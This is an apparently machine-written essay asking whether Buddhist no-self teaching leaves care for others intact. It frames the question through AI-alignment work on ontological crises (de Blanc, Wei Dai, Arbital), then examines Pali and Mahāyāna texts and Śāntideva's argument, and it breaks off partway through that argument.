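# Do People Who Reject the Self Keep Caring for Others? The Evidence from Buddhist No-Self Traditions

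## The argument, and what would count as evidence for it

No-self (*anattā* in Pali, the language of the early Buddhist scriptures) is the Buddhist teaching that no part of a person, and nothing beyond the parts, is a lasting, controlling self. Most people who accept the teaching hold it as a belief. Some meditators also report that their sense of being someone who owns experiences, acts and lasts through time has weakened or disappeared. The traditions that teach no-self also teach compassion, and they expect the people who take the teaching furthest to be kind.

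Whether people who reject the self keep caring for others, and why, matters beyond Buddhism. Ordinary concern seems to require persons to care about. People save for their own old age, worry about their children and pity a stranger in pain. If someone can give up the idea of a self and still care, perhaps human values can survive the loss of the concepts people first held them in. Philosophers have argued about the link between personal identity and concern since the seventeenth century. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers came to a related problem much later, because a machine's goals may refer to things that don't appear in a more accurate model of the world.

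### Values and the things they refer to

In this literature, an ontology is the set of kinds of things that a person or machine takes the world to contain. Ontological revision means replacing one ontology with a more accurate one, which may leave out some things the person or machine valued. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives the example of an agent that was taught classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers wrote that goal in terms of moving atoms. If they give the agent a quantum ontology in which atoms are not basic objects, and may not appear at all, the goal is undefined in the new ontology.

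De Blanc treats a goal as a utility function U, which assigns a number to every state in the agent's model. When the agent replaces its old model, O₀, with a new one, O₁, U is still defined only for the states of O₀. De Blanc therefore uses a function φ to map each new state to the old state it most resembles or, where no single state fits, to a probability distribution over old states. The agent then evaluates a new state s as U(φ(s)).

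Everything then depends on how one chooses φ. De Blanc works with simple models in which the agent takes an action, the world moves to some hidden state, and that state produces an observation. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ holds the probabilities of moving between states; a matrix A holds the probabilities of each observation. The choice of φ should depend only on the structure of the two models, whatever labels their states carry, and models with nearly the same structure should match up nearly one to one. To get this, de Blanc adds a second function running from old to new, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and requires each model to simulate the other. Take a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, let the old model predict the result of an action, and translate the prediction back. The answer should lie close to what the new model predicts directly.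 The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should agree about what the agent will observe. De Blanc therefore picks the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another.

The paper tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. A search program, run ten times from random starting points, found a mapping that sends the new right end to the old right end with certainty and splits the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most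 people would expect.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. For human beings, it matters more that the agent's goal plays no part in the choice of φ, which depends only on how similar the predictions from old and new states are. That is good enough in a corridor, but with persons, two translations might predict equally well and still lead to opposite acts. De Blanc ends by noting that people face ontological crises too, and suggests studying how they reinterpret their values, since this might help in building machines that serve them.

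### Translating or patching

Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, takes up that suggestion and gives a deflating answer. Dai imagines a robot that collects loose change around the house and whose goals refer to coins, furniture and people. A prankster upgrades its model of the world to particle physics, the goals no longer match any input, and the robot crashes. Dai argues that human goals look much like the robot's. The everyday human model of the world contains Self, Other People and Dumb Matter as basic items. It represents pain as a tag on a person, and selfishness requires only special treatment for the object labelled "self".

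People who learn physics do not crash, however. Dai suggests that they mostly do not translate their values into the new picture. They keep the old picture and the old values, and add patches, which are rules that use the new physics in a few limited circumstances to improve a prediction. An engineer can calculate with atoms at work and still care about family members as people, not as collections of atoms. With patches, nobody has to decide which patterns of particles make up pain or oneself. Dai expects patching to fail in a future where minds are copied and merged, because the old labels would no longer refer to anything. Dai presents the hypothesis as an impression, hedged with "as far as I can tell", and reports no experiment.

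Dai also looks for someone who has come through a real ontological crisis, but rejects the usual candidate, the believer who loses faith in God, because removing gods from the everyday model still leaves Self, Other People and Dumb Matter. No-self is a much better candidate by that standard, because it challenges one of those three. A commenter on the essay made the connection to Buddhism, writing that any number of Buddhists have persuaded themselves that they do not exist, but that it is unclear how many merely believe that they believe it. Another replied that the doctrine rules out only an *unchanging* self, so few Buddhists would deny that they exist.

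The argument from no-self traditions can now go into steps.

1. People frame their ordinary values in terms of selves: what will happen to me, to you, to her.
2. A more accurate picture of the world contains no lasting self.
3. Some people have actually adopted that more accurate picture.
4. Those people still care for others.
5. Their care is the value they had before, carried over into the new picture. It is neither a new value that replaced the old one nor a remnant of a picture they never gave up.
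6. Therefore human values can survive an ontological revision that removes a concept in which people framed them.

This argument differs from the old Buddhist one, revived by the philosopher Derek Parfit, that people *ought* to care for everyone because the self is unreal. A person could accept all six steps and reject that moral argument, or the reverse. Steps 3 to 5 are claims about what happens in human beings, which historians and psychologists can check.

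How large a revision step 2 describes depends on what exactly the person has given up. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an article from an online encyclopedia with much on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want), uses heat as an example. Someone who values warmth can go on valuing it after learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles, because warmth still exists and has turned out to have parts. Someone who built a theory of value on caloric, the fluid chemists once took heat to be, has a harder problem because caloric doesn't exist. The article advises this person to return to the feeling for warmth and start again from there, rather than look for the fluid most like caloric. An immortal soul resembles caloric, while the everyday person, a body with a history and a name, looks more like heat. A Buddhist who has dropped only the soul has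 therefore revised far less than one who no longer divides the world into "me" and the rest, and it is the second Buddhist whose behavior would be useful evidence.

### Three ways of rejecting the self, and three kinds of concern

Step 3 runs together conditions that may have little to do with each other.

- Doctrinal rejection is the sincere assertion that there is no lasting self, whatever one feels. It does not require meditation. Parfit reached a similar view by argument and, in a passage from 1984 that Moore and Gottlieb reprint in *Can you be selfish without a self?*, a set of university lecture notes, reported caring less about the rest of his own life and more about the lives of others.
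- Ego dissolution is a temporary loss or strong weakening of the sense of self, in meditation or under drugs. It may last minutes, and it may leave the person's beliefs as they were.
- Lasting loss of self is a weakening or loss of the sense of self that continues in daily life for months or years.

A scholar-monk may have the first without the others, and someone who has taken psilocybin may have had the second and still believe in a soul.

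Step 4 also needs distinctions, because "caring" covers several attitudes, and a person could easily lose one and keep another. Self-regarding concern is special concern for one's own future, survival and interests. Particular attachment is love or loyalty to specific people, such as one's own child, that one does not owe to everyone. Impartial care is concern for anyone's suffering. A parent who loses the sense of self, becomes gentle with strangers and stops minding whether the children visit has kept impartial care but lost particular attachment. Most people would count particular attachment as a large part of human values, so evidence about impartial care alone would support only a small part of step 6.

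### One dose of painkiller

A calculation shows how much the new ontology leaves undecided. Suppose someone gives a unit of their own future pain a weight of 1 and a unit of a stranger's a weight of 0.1. They have one dose of painkiller. If they give it away, they will suffer 6 units of pain tomorrow; if they keep it, the stranger will suffer 20. Keeping it is worth 6 × 1 = 6 and giving it away is worth 20 × 0.1 = 2, so they keep it.

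If there are no persons, only streams of momentary events, each causing the next, the pains are still 6 units in one stream and 20 in the other. But the weights were assigned to "me" and "a stranger", and neither exists on this view. Someone who accepts it has to decide what to assign the weights to instead.

| What happens to "me" | Worth of keeping the dose | Worth of giving it away | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
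| It becomes the causal stream that this decision belongs to | 6 | 2 | Keep |
| It drops out, and pain counts equally wherever it occurs | 6 | 20 | Give |
| It drops out, and the weights drop out with it | 0 | 0 | Indifferent |

The facts are the same in all three rows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) makes the general point that a theory of identity doesn't directly imply anything about what anyone ought to do. A philosopher who agrees that persons are nothing over and above bodies, brains and mental events still has at least four candidates for the unit that ethics should deal with: the living human organism; the person, held together by overlapping chains of memory and intention; the shorter-lived self, held together by strong direct connections; and the momentary experiencer. Parfit named two possible responses. On the Moderate Claim, psychological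 continuity justifies special concern in place of identity, as in the first row. On the Extreme Claim, only a deep further fact of identity could have justified special concern, so without that fact the concern has no ground. In his 1984 book, Parfit thought one could defend either claim and also reasonably deny it.

An earlier paper, Parfit's *Personal Identity and Rationality* (1982), compares the deep fact to the sun and the ordinary continuities of memory and character to the moon in daytime. When the sun sets, the moon may be the brightest thing in the sky. Similarly, someone who loses the deep fact *may* go on caring about the continuities, but the comparison gives no reason why they must. Arbital's article agrees, because an agent that has stopped valuing warmth and an agent that values particle motion are both consistent, so wanting to be consistent gives no reason to prefer one over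 the other.

The same paper by Parfit suggests another row. Connections of memory, intention and character weaken over the decades, and Parfit argues that it is not irrational to care less about the parts of one's future to which one is less connected. If the weight on one's own pain falls from 1 to *w*, keeping the dose is worth 6*w* and giving it away is worth 2, so the choice flips once *w* drops below one third. A person who expects the 6 units of pain in fifty years might give the dose away for this reason alone, without caring more about strangers than before.

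Giving the dose away is therefore ambiguous evidence. It could mean that the giver now gives the stranger's pain a weight of 1, or that the weight of the giver's own pain has fallen to the stranger's 0.1. In the second case the weighted values are 0.6 and 2, so the stranger still gets the painkiller, even though the giver now cares very little about either pain. An experiment that only sets the subject's interests against another person's cannot distinguish growing compassion from fading self-interest. To do that, it would also have to include a choice between a stranger's pain and something the subject values for other reasons, such as a piece of work or a landscape.

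Keeping the dose is also ambiguous, because a person who has moved their concern onto a causal stream behaves exactly like one who never revised anything. De Blanc's method would probably lead to this shift in concern, since describing someone as a person or as the matching stream gives nearly the same predictions about who will wince and who will remember it.

### Three explanations of apparent survival

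Suppose a group of people sincerely reject the self and plainly care for others, so steps 3 and 4 look true. This could have happened in three different ways.

Caring for others may never have depended on the concept of a self. Perhaps pity responds to a face twisted in pain, without any theory of what lies behind the face. The philosopher Mark Johnston defends a view of persons that supports this. According to Hidalgo's *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism?* (2024), Johnston rejects the principle that a thing can matter only if its parts matter. If that principle held, nothing would matter, since everything consists of particles and particles do not matter in themselves. On Johnston's view, a person can matter without having a soul, just as a painting can be valuable although its paint and canvas are not. Hidalgo defends a Buddhist position against Johnston but grants that Parfit's replies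 to this argument fail. If Johnston is right, step 1 is false in the sense the argument needs, and it is no more surprising that Buddhists care for others than that physicists do while believing people are made of particles.

Alternatively, the value did depend on the concept, and people translated it. Only this would make step 5 true. The LessWrong post *Which values are stable under ontology shifts?* gives a reason to think such translation is difficult. It argues that human values grew out of rough rules of thumb, which tend to fail once people understand the matter well. For example, it is hard to keep objecting to betting after deciding that every action is a kind of bet. Commenters replied that people did not stop valuing each other when they learned they were made of atoms, and one proposed that "values" might just mean whatever survives a change of ontology. That proposal would make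 step 6 true by definition, so evidence from monks or meditators could not count for or against it.

Another possibility is that the new belief never affected the person's motivation. This is Dai's patching applied to the self: the person can explain no-self at length but still flinches, plans and loves as everyone else does. Psychologists have found something similar with scientific beliefs. In a 2012 experiment by Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel, described in Scientific American, 150 college students judged 200 statements as true or false. Half fitted naive intuition and half went against it. The students were slower and less accurate on the second kind. Shtulman and Young, in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, give the example of "bubbles have weight", which people verify less easily than "bricks have weight". The old theory evidently persists after people learn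 the new one. Arbital's article supposes the same about feeling, which it says attaches automatically only to the mind's built-in picture of the world.

The three explanations predict different things, provided one looks at more than kindness.

| Explanation | Unguarded reactions about oneself | Care for others while the belief takes hold | Cases where the old and new pictures disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
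| The value never depended on the concept | Change | Stays steady | Care for others is the same under either description |
| People translated the value | May change or stay | Wavers, then settles, perhaps on different people | Judgements follow the new picture |
| The belief never reached motivation | Stay as they were | Stays steady | Judgements follow the old picture |

The second column is the easiest to fill. Self-regarding concern is the attitude most closely tied to the concept of a self, so it should change first if the belief in no-self has any effect. Fear of one's own death is an obvious measure, and researchers have surveyed Tibetan monks and nuns about death and generosity. Another would be a timed test modeled on Shtulman's. If experienced meditators take longer to agree that no one owns their thoughts than that no one owns the clouds, the earlier belief in a self still influences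 them. Unchanged self-concern is not conclusive evidence that someone still believes in a self, though, because a person who has transferred that concern to a causal stream would show it too.

Moore and Gottlieb use a case of Parfit's in which a transporter builds a healthy copy of a traveller on Mars but leaves the original on Earth with a few days to live. If a traveller who rejects the self now cares about memory and intention wherever they continue, the coming death on Earth should be much less frightening. Dread as strong as anyone else's would suggest that the traveller's concern is still for a self. But the traveller may just say what the doctrine requires, which is easy to do when the case is hypothetical.

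Telling the first two explanations apart requires evidence from the same people before, during and after their change of view, and most of the available evidence does not come in that form. Monks who learned the doctrine as small boys never held the other view as adults, and so had little to translate. They can show that a person can hold a no-self ontology and still care for others, but this falls short of step 5. Those monks have usually also had years of training in compassion, which might have produced their care whatever they believed about the self. People who lose the sense of self without such training would be a cleaner case.

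Even the wording of a questionnaire can invalidate the test. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper on AI alignment, argues that collecting more preferences will not help when the categories behind a value change meaning, because people state those preferences in the old vocabulary. A researcher who asks a nun how much she cares about her future self faces the same problem. If she answers "very much", she may mean the self she has renounced, or she may be using "self" in the everyday way, for the stream of events that people will call by her name next year.

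## Buddhist texts on the self and on ethics without one

The nun's own tradition allows her to use "self" in both ways. Buddhist writers deny something fairly specific about persons, but they also have a rule for how to keep talking about them. Their oldest sources are the discourses, or suttas, of the Pali canon, which monks recited from memory for several centuries before anyone wrote them down. The Mahāyāna, a movement that began around the start of the common era and now prevails in Tibet and East Asia, added its own scriptures.

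### The five aggregates

In *The Five (Brethren)*, the discourse Buddhists usually call the Anattalakkhaṇa Sutta, the Buddha tells his first five followers that a person consists of five aggregates and argues that none of them is the self. The aggregates are form (the body), feeling (the pleasant, painful or neutral tone of an experience), perception (recognising what a thing is), fabrications (intentions, habits and other mental activity) and consciousness (awareness of an object).

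A note to dhamma.gift's *The Characteristic of Nonself*, a translation of the same discourse by the American monk Bhikkhu Bodhi, separates two arguments. The first starts from lack of control. If the body were the self, it would not fall ill, and its owner could decide how it should be. Bodies do fall ill, and nobody can decide otherwise, so the body is not the self. The Buddha repeats this for the other four aggregates. The second argument starts from impermanence. The Buddha asks whether the body is permanent, and the monks say it isn't. He asks whether something impermanent brings ease or suffering, and they say suffering. He then asks whether it is fitting to regard such a thing as "mine", "what I am" or "my self", and they say no.

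Both arguments leave gaps. People have some control over their bodies, since they can lift an arm even if they can't choose to stay well. The Buddha does not explain why a self would need full control. Showing that five things are not the self also does not rule out a sixth. Bodhi closes that gap by citing another of the Buddha's statements, that *all* phenomena are nonself, which excludes any other candidate.

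The monks are to apply the formula "this is not mine" to every form, internal or external. External forms include other people's bodies, so a monk who follows the instruction also learns to think "not mine" about a wife or a son. The Buddha says that someone who sees this becomes disenchanted with the aggregates, then dispassionate, and then free. All five listeners become arahants, people who have completed the path, while he is speaking. He never mentions compassion in the discourse, so a reader would need other texts to learn whether care for others survives the end of passion that he promises.

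### A thesis about persons or a way of looking

Monks and scholars still disagree about whether anattā is a claim about what exists. Much of the argument concerns a short scene in dhamma.gift's *Ānanda*, again in Bodhi's translation. A wanderer called Vacchagotta asks the Buddha whether there is a self, and then whether there is no self. The Buddha stays silent both times, and Vacchagotta leaves. The Buddha then tells his attendant, Ānanda, why he didn't answer. Saying yes would have meant siding with the eternalists and contradicting the knowledge that all phenomena are nonself. If he had said no, he would have been siding with the annihilationists, who held that death destroys the self, and Vacchagotta, already confused, would have thought that he used to have a self and had now lost it.

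In *The Not-self Strategy*, first written in 1993, Thanissaro Bhikkhu, an American monk of the Thai forest tradition, argues that the Buddha stayed silent because he never meant to answer whether there is a self. He treats the not-self teaching as a practice for ending clinging to the aggregates. Bodhi, in *Anattā as Strategy and Ontology*, agrees that the teaching is a strategy but holds that it works only because it corrects a mistake about what exists. In his note on the Vacchagotta scene, he adds that the Buddha's two stated reasons for silence concern misunderstanding, and that neither implies the Buddha had no view.

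In reply, Thanissaro argues in *The Limits of Description* that Bodhi's case depends on defining a self as something permanent, and that the Buddha never defined it that way. One discourse sorts theories of the self by whether the self has form, whether it is finite, and whether it already has these qualities, acquires them naturally or acquires them through practice. Only two of the twelve resulting kinds of theory involve an unchanging self. People also cling to selves they know to be temporary. Someone who identifies with a body that will die may do worse things to keep it alive than a believer in an immortal soul would.

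On Bodhi's reading, the practitioner stops believing that a self exists, as the argument for surviving values requires, but still accepts that there is a changing person. On Thanissaro's, the practitioner makes no final claim about what exists but stops identifying with anything, including a self that everyone agrees is temporary. This is a smaller change in ontology but probably a larger change in how someone lives. If Thanissaro is right about the Buddha, the earliest Buddhists are poor examples of people who reject the self as a matter of doctrine, because they would have declined to assert that there is no self. He maintains this position in *Did the Buddha Really Teach That There Is No Self?* (2026), a podcast interview for the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, where he again describes not-self as a strategy and says the practitioner eventually gives up all views on the way to awakening.

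The oldest texts give Thanissaro some support. According to *The ātman and its negation*, a study of how the doctrine developed, the early literature hardly ever states that there is no self, and perhaps only one Pali discourse does so explicitly. But Thanissaro grants that Bodhi's thesis has a long history in Buddhist philosophy. Whatever the Buddha intended, many later Buddhists learned no-self as a truth about what exists, and their values are the ones relevant to the argument.

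### The chariot and the two truths

The one explicit discourse on no-self comes from a nun, Vajirā, who compares a living being to a chariot. *The Questions of King Milinda*, a later Pali dialogue between a king and a monk called Nāgasena, quotes her verse. Nāgasena introduces himself by saying that his name is only a "designation in common use" and that no permanent individual corresponds to it.

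The king immediately raises a moral objection. If there is no such individual, he asks, who receives the robes and food that people give to monks? Who meditates, and who kills or steals? There would be no merit or guilt, he says, and a man who killed Nāgasena would commit no murder. The king then asks whether Nāgasena is his hair, nails, teeth, or any of his other body parts, organs or fluids. He asks the same about each of the five aggregates, all of them together, and something outside them. Nāgasena says no every time, and the king concludes that "Nāgasena" is an empty sound.

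Nāgasena asks how the king travelled, and the king says he came in a chariot. Nāgasena asks the same questions about its pole, axle, wheels, yoke and goad, gets the same answers, and accuses the king of lying. The king protests that he told the truth, because people use the word "chariot" when all those parts are present. Nāgasena agrees, and says that the name "Nāgasena" is used in the same way.

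He never comes back to the murder. An easy answer would be that if people may use the name whenever the parts are there, they may presumably use "murder" whenever someone destroys the arrangement. But the king drops the point, and the dialogue moves on to praise. Editors may have caused some of the awkwardness. *The Opening Debate in the Milindapañha* (Anālayo, 2021) compares the Pali text with a Chinese version and finds that the Pali debate has expanded in a way that partly obscures its original course.

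Buddhist philosophers developed this way of speaking into the distinction between conventional and ultimate truth. The statement "Nāgasena exists" is conventionally true because the ordinary conditions for using his name are met, but ultimately false because nothing the name refers to remains after analysis. In the longest chapter of an early treatise, Moggaliputta Tissa already asks whether there is a soul "in the high and truest sense of the word", according to the introduction to the English translation *Questions of King Milinda Part 02*. Nāgārjuna, the Indian philosopher whose work underlies much Mahāyāna thought, later argued that the parts have no more independent existence than the chariot does. He also held that nobody can teach the ultimate truth without relying on conventional speech.

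In practice, the distinction is a rule about how to talk. A Buddhist may say that Nāgasena is ill, owes a debt or has a sister, provided they don't take the name to stand for something beyond the parts and the connections between them. The nun can plan for next year under the same condition.

The rule is a problem for anyone who wants no-self to favour compassion, because "my old age" is as valid in conventional speech as "your pain". Someone could follow the rule and understand ultimate truth perfectly, yet still put themselves first, as in the first row of the painkiller table. Getting from no-self to impartial care requires a further argument, such as the one the Indian monk Śāntideva offered in the eighth century.

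### Two kinds of self-grasping

Liberation takes more than changing one's mind. In *'I Have This Feeling of Not Really Being Here'*, Lindahl and Britton (2019) review the scholarship on anattā and cite Rudd's doubt that dropping the belief in an enduring self could, by itself, transform a person as deeply as liberation is said to do. Buddhist authors had a similar doubt and concluded that people make the mistake of assuming such a self at two levels.

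Tsongkhapa, the Tibetan philosopher who founded the Geluk school around 1400, distinguished philosophical self-grasping, which people acquire from bad arguments, from innate self-grasping, which they have without any argument. According to *Ego, Egoism and the Impact of Religion on Ethical Experience* (Garfield, Nichols and colleagues, 2015), Tsongkhapa thought that good philosophy could remove the philosophical kind, but philosophers in his tradition hold that only years of meditation can remove the innate kind.

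Candrakīrti, an earlier Indian philosopher whom Tsongkhapa followed closely, scorned people who confused the two. *Candrakīrti on the Use and Misuse of the Chariot Argument* discusses a verse in which he sarcastically praises the claim that someone could stop identifying with an "I" just by giving up the idea of a permanent self. In the next verse, he compares this to a man who sees a snake in the wall of his house and calms himself by observing that there is no elephant.

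In a much older discourse, *About Khemaka*, a monk describes the condition from his own experience. Khemaka is seriously ill and in pain when some elders send a messenger to ask whether he takes any of the five aggregates to be his self. He says he doesn't, and they reply that he must then be an arahant. Khemaka says he isn't, because although he doesn't think "I am this" about any aggregate, "I am" has not gone away. When the elders press him to explain, he compares the feeling to the scent of a lotus, which belongs to the flower and not to any one petal. He says that even after a monk has given up the view of self, a remnant of "I am" stays with him, like the smell of lye on a washed cloth, and that it fades if he keeps watching the aggregates arise and pass away. Bodhi, in a note that the translator Piya Tan reprints, calls this remnant an "odor of subjectivity".

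Khemaka no longer believed in a self, but he knew he still had a sense of one. In Wei Dai's terms, he had patched his picture of the world without replacing it. A Buddhist who accepts Khemaka's account should therefore expect ordinary believers to remain about as frightened and partial to themselves as they were before they accepted the doctrine.

That expectation makes the teaching hard to test, because a defender can explain a learned monk's selfishness by saying that his innate self-grasping is intact and a meditator's kindness by saying that it has gone. A fair test would need a separate sign of innate self-grasping, such as an unguarded reaction to danger. The only evidence in Khemaka's case is what he says about himself.

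### If no one acts, who does wrong?

The monks who preserved the discourses knew that someone might use no-self as an excuse for wrongdoing. In *The Great Full-Moon Night Discourse*, the Buddha has just taught that one should see each aggregate as "not my self". A monk in the audience wonders what self these deeds will touch if what does them is not a self. He is asking about karma, the principle that intentional deeds have results for the one who does them, in this life or a later one. If there is no self to receive those results, he seems to have no reason to fear them.

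The Buddha reads the monk's mind. He tells the assembly that only a senseless person, ignorant and overcome with craving, would try to outsmart the teaching like this. Then he takes them through the questions about impermanence again, and sixty monks become free. He doesn't explain how a deed can have results for its doer when no doer lasts. The translator's introduction treats this omission as deliberate, because the teaching is meant to loosen clinging and the monk has used it as a theory. Other Buddhist texts do offer a theory, in which the results occur later in the same causal stream as the deed. On that account, the monk brought a self back in when he asked which one the results would touch. On either reading, the Buddha criticises the monk's motive in this discourse but gives no argument against his inference.

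*The Fruits of the Contemplative Life* has a more violent example. King Ajātasattu, who killed his father for the throne, tells the Buddha about six other teachers he has consulted. One of them, Pakudha Kaccāyana, taught that there are seven uncreated substances: earth, liquid, fire, wind, pleasure, pain and the soul. None of them can change or affect another. He concluded that nobody kills anybody, and that when a sword cuts off a head, the sword only passes between the substances.

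Pakudha's list includes a soul, so his view is not an example of no-self. He held that murder is impossible because the soul is indestructible. Ajita Kesakambalin, another of the six, comes closer to a no-self view. He taught that a person is a composite of four elements, which scatter at death, that good and bad actions have no results, and that "generosity is taught by idiots". So at least one Indian thinker, as Buddhists remembered him, both reduced the person to parts and rejected ethics. Some Buddhists later used their own doctrine of emptiness to excuse killing. People who see a person as a collection of parts evidently hold very different moralities, depending on what else they believe.

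The king complains that neither teacher answered his question about what visible benefit the religious life brings. He says it was as if he had asked about a mango and heard about a breadfruit. The Buddha does not refute Pakudha either. He describes the Buddhist training at length, and at the end Ajātasattu confesses to killing his father. The Buddha agrees that the king killed a righteous man and accepts the confession, though he could have told him that a sword had passed between aggregates. After Ajātasattu leaves, the Buddha tells the monks that this deed has just kept the king from a first glimpse of awakening.

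Ānanda discusses the sword doctrine in dhamma.gift's *Sandakasutta*, where it is combined with a fatalist teaching, probably through an error in transmission. He imagines a sensible man listening to a teacher who holds this view. If the teacher is right, they will both reach the same end, even though the teacher goes naked, squats for hours and pulls out his own hair while the listener wears sandalwood scent and lives in a house full of children. The man concludes that the austerities are pointless and leaves. He claims only that the view gives him no reason to practise under this teacher, not that it is false.

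According to a note to the same discourse, these amoralist teachers practised celibacy and austerity, against their own principles. But almost everything in these passages comes from the teachers' rivals, who had reason to make them look inconsistent.

### Care for beings who do not exist

Mahāyāna authors put the difficulty of caring for others without a self at the centre of their ethics. In the Diamond Sutra, the Buddha tells his disciple Subhūti that a bodhisattva, someone who seeks awakening for the sake of all beings, should resolve to lead every being to final liberation. The bodhisattva should also understand that when countless beings have been liberated, no being has actually been liberated. Anyone who still has the idea of a self, a being or a person, he says, is not a bodhisattva.

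The two truths remove the contradiction, because the bodhisattva makes the vow in conventional terms and the denial in ultimate ones. But the bodhisattva has to keep both sets of terms, and the sutra doesn't translate "liberate a being" into terms that don't refer to beings, as the kind of ontological revision de Blanc described would require. The sutra explains what the bodhisattva should want more clearly than it explains why someone who had lost the idea of a being would keep wanting it.

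This ideal concerns impartial care. The older stories present attachment to particular people much less favorably. In the Udāna, a Pali collection of the Buddha's inspired sayings, the former wife of a monk called Saṅgāmaji brings their infant son to him. She asks him three times to support her, and he doesn't answer. She puts the child down in front of him, says it is his son and walks away. He neither looks at the boy nor speaks to him. Watching from a distance, she concludes that he doesn't want even his child, so she returns and takes the baby home. The Buddha praises Saṅgāmaji for feeling no delight when she came and no grief when she left.

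The story gives no sign that Saṅgāmaji had replaced love for his own son with equal concern for everyone. Impartial care would have been a reason to help the woman who asks for help and the baby lying on the ground, even if they were strangers.

The Vessantara Jātaka tells of the Buddha's last human life before the one in which he became the Buddha. Prince Vessantara has vowed to refuse no request. Living in exile in the forest, he gives his son and daughter to an old brahmin who wants them as servants and beats them as he leads them away. Later he gives away his wife. He gets all of them back in the end. Unlike Saṅgāmaji, Vessantara suffers terribly and is tempted to go after the brahmin and take the children back. In another canonical version he says that he did not dislike his children, but that awakening was dearer to him. He remains attached to them but values awakening more. He gives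 them away to perfect his generosity, not because of insight into no-self, so the story shows how high that tradition ranked giving above family but very little about how losing the sense of self affects love.

The Mettā Sutta, which Buddhists across South-East Asia recite, teaches that one should cultivate a boundless heart towards all beings, as a mother would protect her only child with her own life. A person who succeeded would love everyone with a mother's intensity but without her partiality. A mother who followed this teaching too literally would leave her own child worse off, since someone willing to die for anyone will sooner or later have to choose whom to protect. The sutta does not discuss such choices. A monk who has already left his relatives, as the training in *The Fruits of the Contemplative Life* requires, would face fewer of them than a parent.

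### One training for ethics and insight

In that training, a monk who has left home first gives up killing and becomes, in the Buddha's words to Ajātasattu, "compassionate for the welfare of all living beings". He also gives up theft, lies and divisive speech, and learns to restrain his senses and be content with little. Then he meditates and clears his mind of ill will. He gains the insight that frees him only at the end of the training, after deep concentration. By then he has practised compassion for years. In many traditions he will also have spent long periods on loving-kindness meditation, in which he wishes happiness to himself, to friends, to strangers and finally to enemies.

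Mahāyāna teachers connect insight into no-self with ethics even more closely. Garfield and colleagues point out that these teachers list wisdom and meditation as virtues alongside generosity and patience, and count confusion about the self as a moral fault. Students of that tradition learn from the start that recognizing there is no self and caring for others belong together.

An accomplished monk's kindness is therefore weak evidence about the effects of insight, since his training in compassion may have produced it. The Buddha's remark about King Ajātasattu also suggests that bad conduct, in his case killing his father, can keep a person from gaining insight. If so, those who gain it will be kinder than average even if insight doesn't change how they treat others. Traditional monasteries try not to produce people who have insight without ethics, so they offer few cases that could separate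 these causes.

The texts alone cannot settle whether people who reject the self keep caring for others, because they prescribe how people should live. Lindahl and Britton note that Buddhist literature contains very few first-person reports of meditation, and that scholars who try to reconstruct experience from it face serious methodological problems. The discourses also follow formulas. For example, sixty monks are liberated while listening to the Buddha on the full-moon night, and sixty-some while listening to Khemaka. These numbers don't come from interviews with the monks about how they felt, let alone from observing how they treated each other over the next year.

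The same texts are much better evidence about ideals. They evidently treat denying the self as compatible with forbidding murder, and they predict that self-regarding concern will lapse. Some praise men who had stopped responding to their own children. Large communities taught these things together for many centuries, so people can at least profess the combination.

The texts also lead to predictions about living Buddhists. Garfield and colleagues reason that people who grow up with these teachings should believe less in a lasting self, fear death less, especially the prospect of ceasing to exist, and care more about benefiting others. They add that these effects may be strongest in people who devote themselves to studying the tradition. Tsongkhapa's distinction suggests a different prediction for a monk who has studied for twenty years but meditated little. His studies have dealt only with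 philosophical self-grasping, so he may be as afraid of dying, and as reluctant to give up his medicine, as someone who has never read a Buddhist book.

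## Philosophical arguments from no-self to concern for others

Buddhist authors who expected the teaching of no-self to make people more generous also tried to explain why it should. Philosophers most often discuss the explanation in Śāntideva's *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, a long poem on how to live as a bodhisattva. In verses 90 to 103 of chapter 8, he seems to argue that a person who sees that there is no self has as much reason to relieve anyone else's suffering as their own. If he is right, we should expect Buddhists who think consistently to be kind. Otherwise their kindness must come from somewhere else, perhaps a value they held before they stopped believing in a self.

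### Śāntideva's argument

Śāntideva begins the passage by observing that everyone wants happiness and dislikes suffering, and he asks what is so special about him that he defends only himself. In verse 97, he answers the natural objection that other people's suffering doesn't hurt him. The suffering of his future body doesn't hurt him now either, he replies, yet he takes precautions against it. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick asked nearly the same question in 1874, in a passage that the website Vaccha reprints. If the self is only a series of feelings, he asked, why should one part of the series care more about another part than about any other series?

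Priest, Garfield and Jenkins (2014), in *The Śāntideva Passage*, answer that a person has a causal connection to their own future that they don't have to other people. Someone who drinks too much tonight will have the hangover tomorrow, so it makes sense to stop. That difference is real, but the same drinker may also keep the neighbours awake and give them headaches. If causing a headache gives him a reason to prevent it, he has a reason to prevent theirs as well as his own. To favour himself, he must add that a headache in his own stream counts for more, which is the claim Śāntideva wants him to defend.

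The central argument comes in verses 101 to 103, and one can set it out like this.

1. A series, such as a queue, or a collection, such as an army, is nothing real beyond its members.
2. A person is a series of momentary events and, at any one moment, a collection of parts.
3. So nobody exists to own any suffering.
4. So "this suffering is mine" gives no reason to prevent one suffering and ignore another.
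5. Everyone agrees that there is reason to prevent suffering.
6. So there is reason to prevent all suffering or there is reason to prevent none, one's own included.
7. Given step 5, there is reason to prevent all of it.

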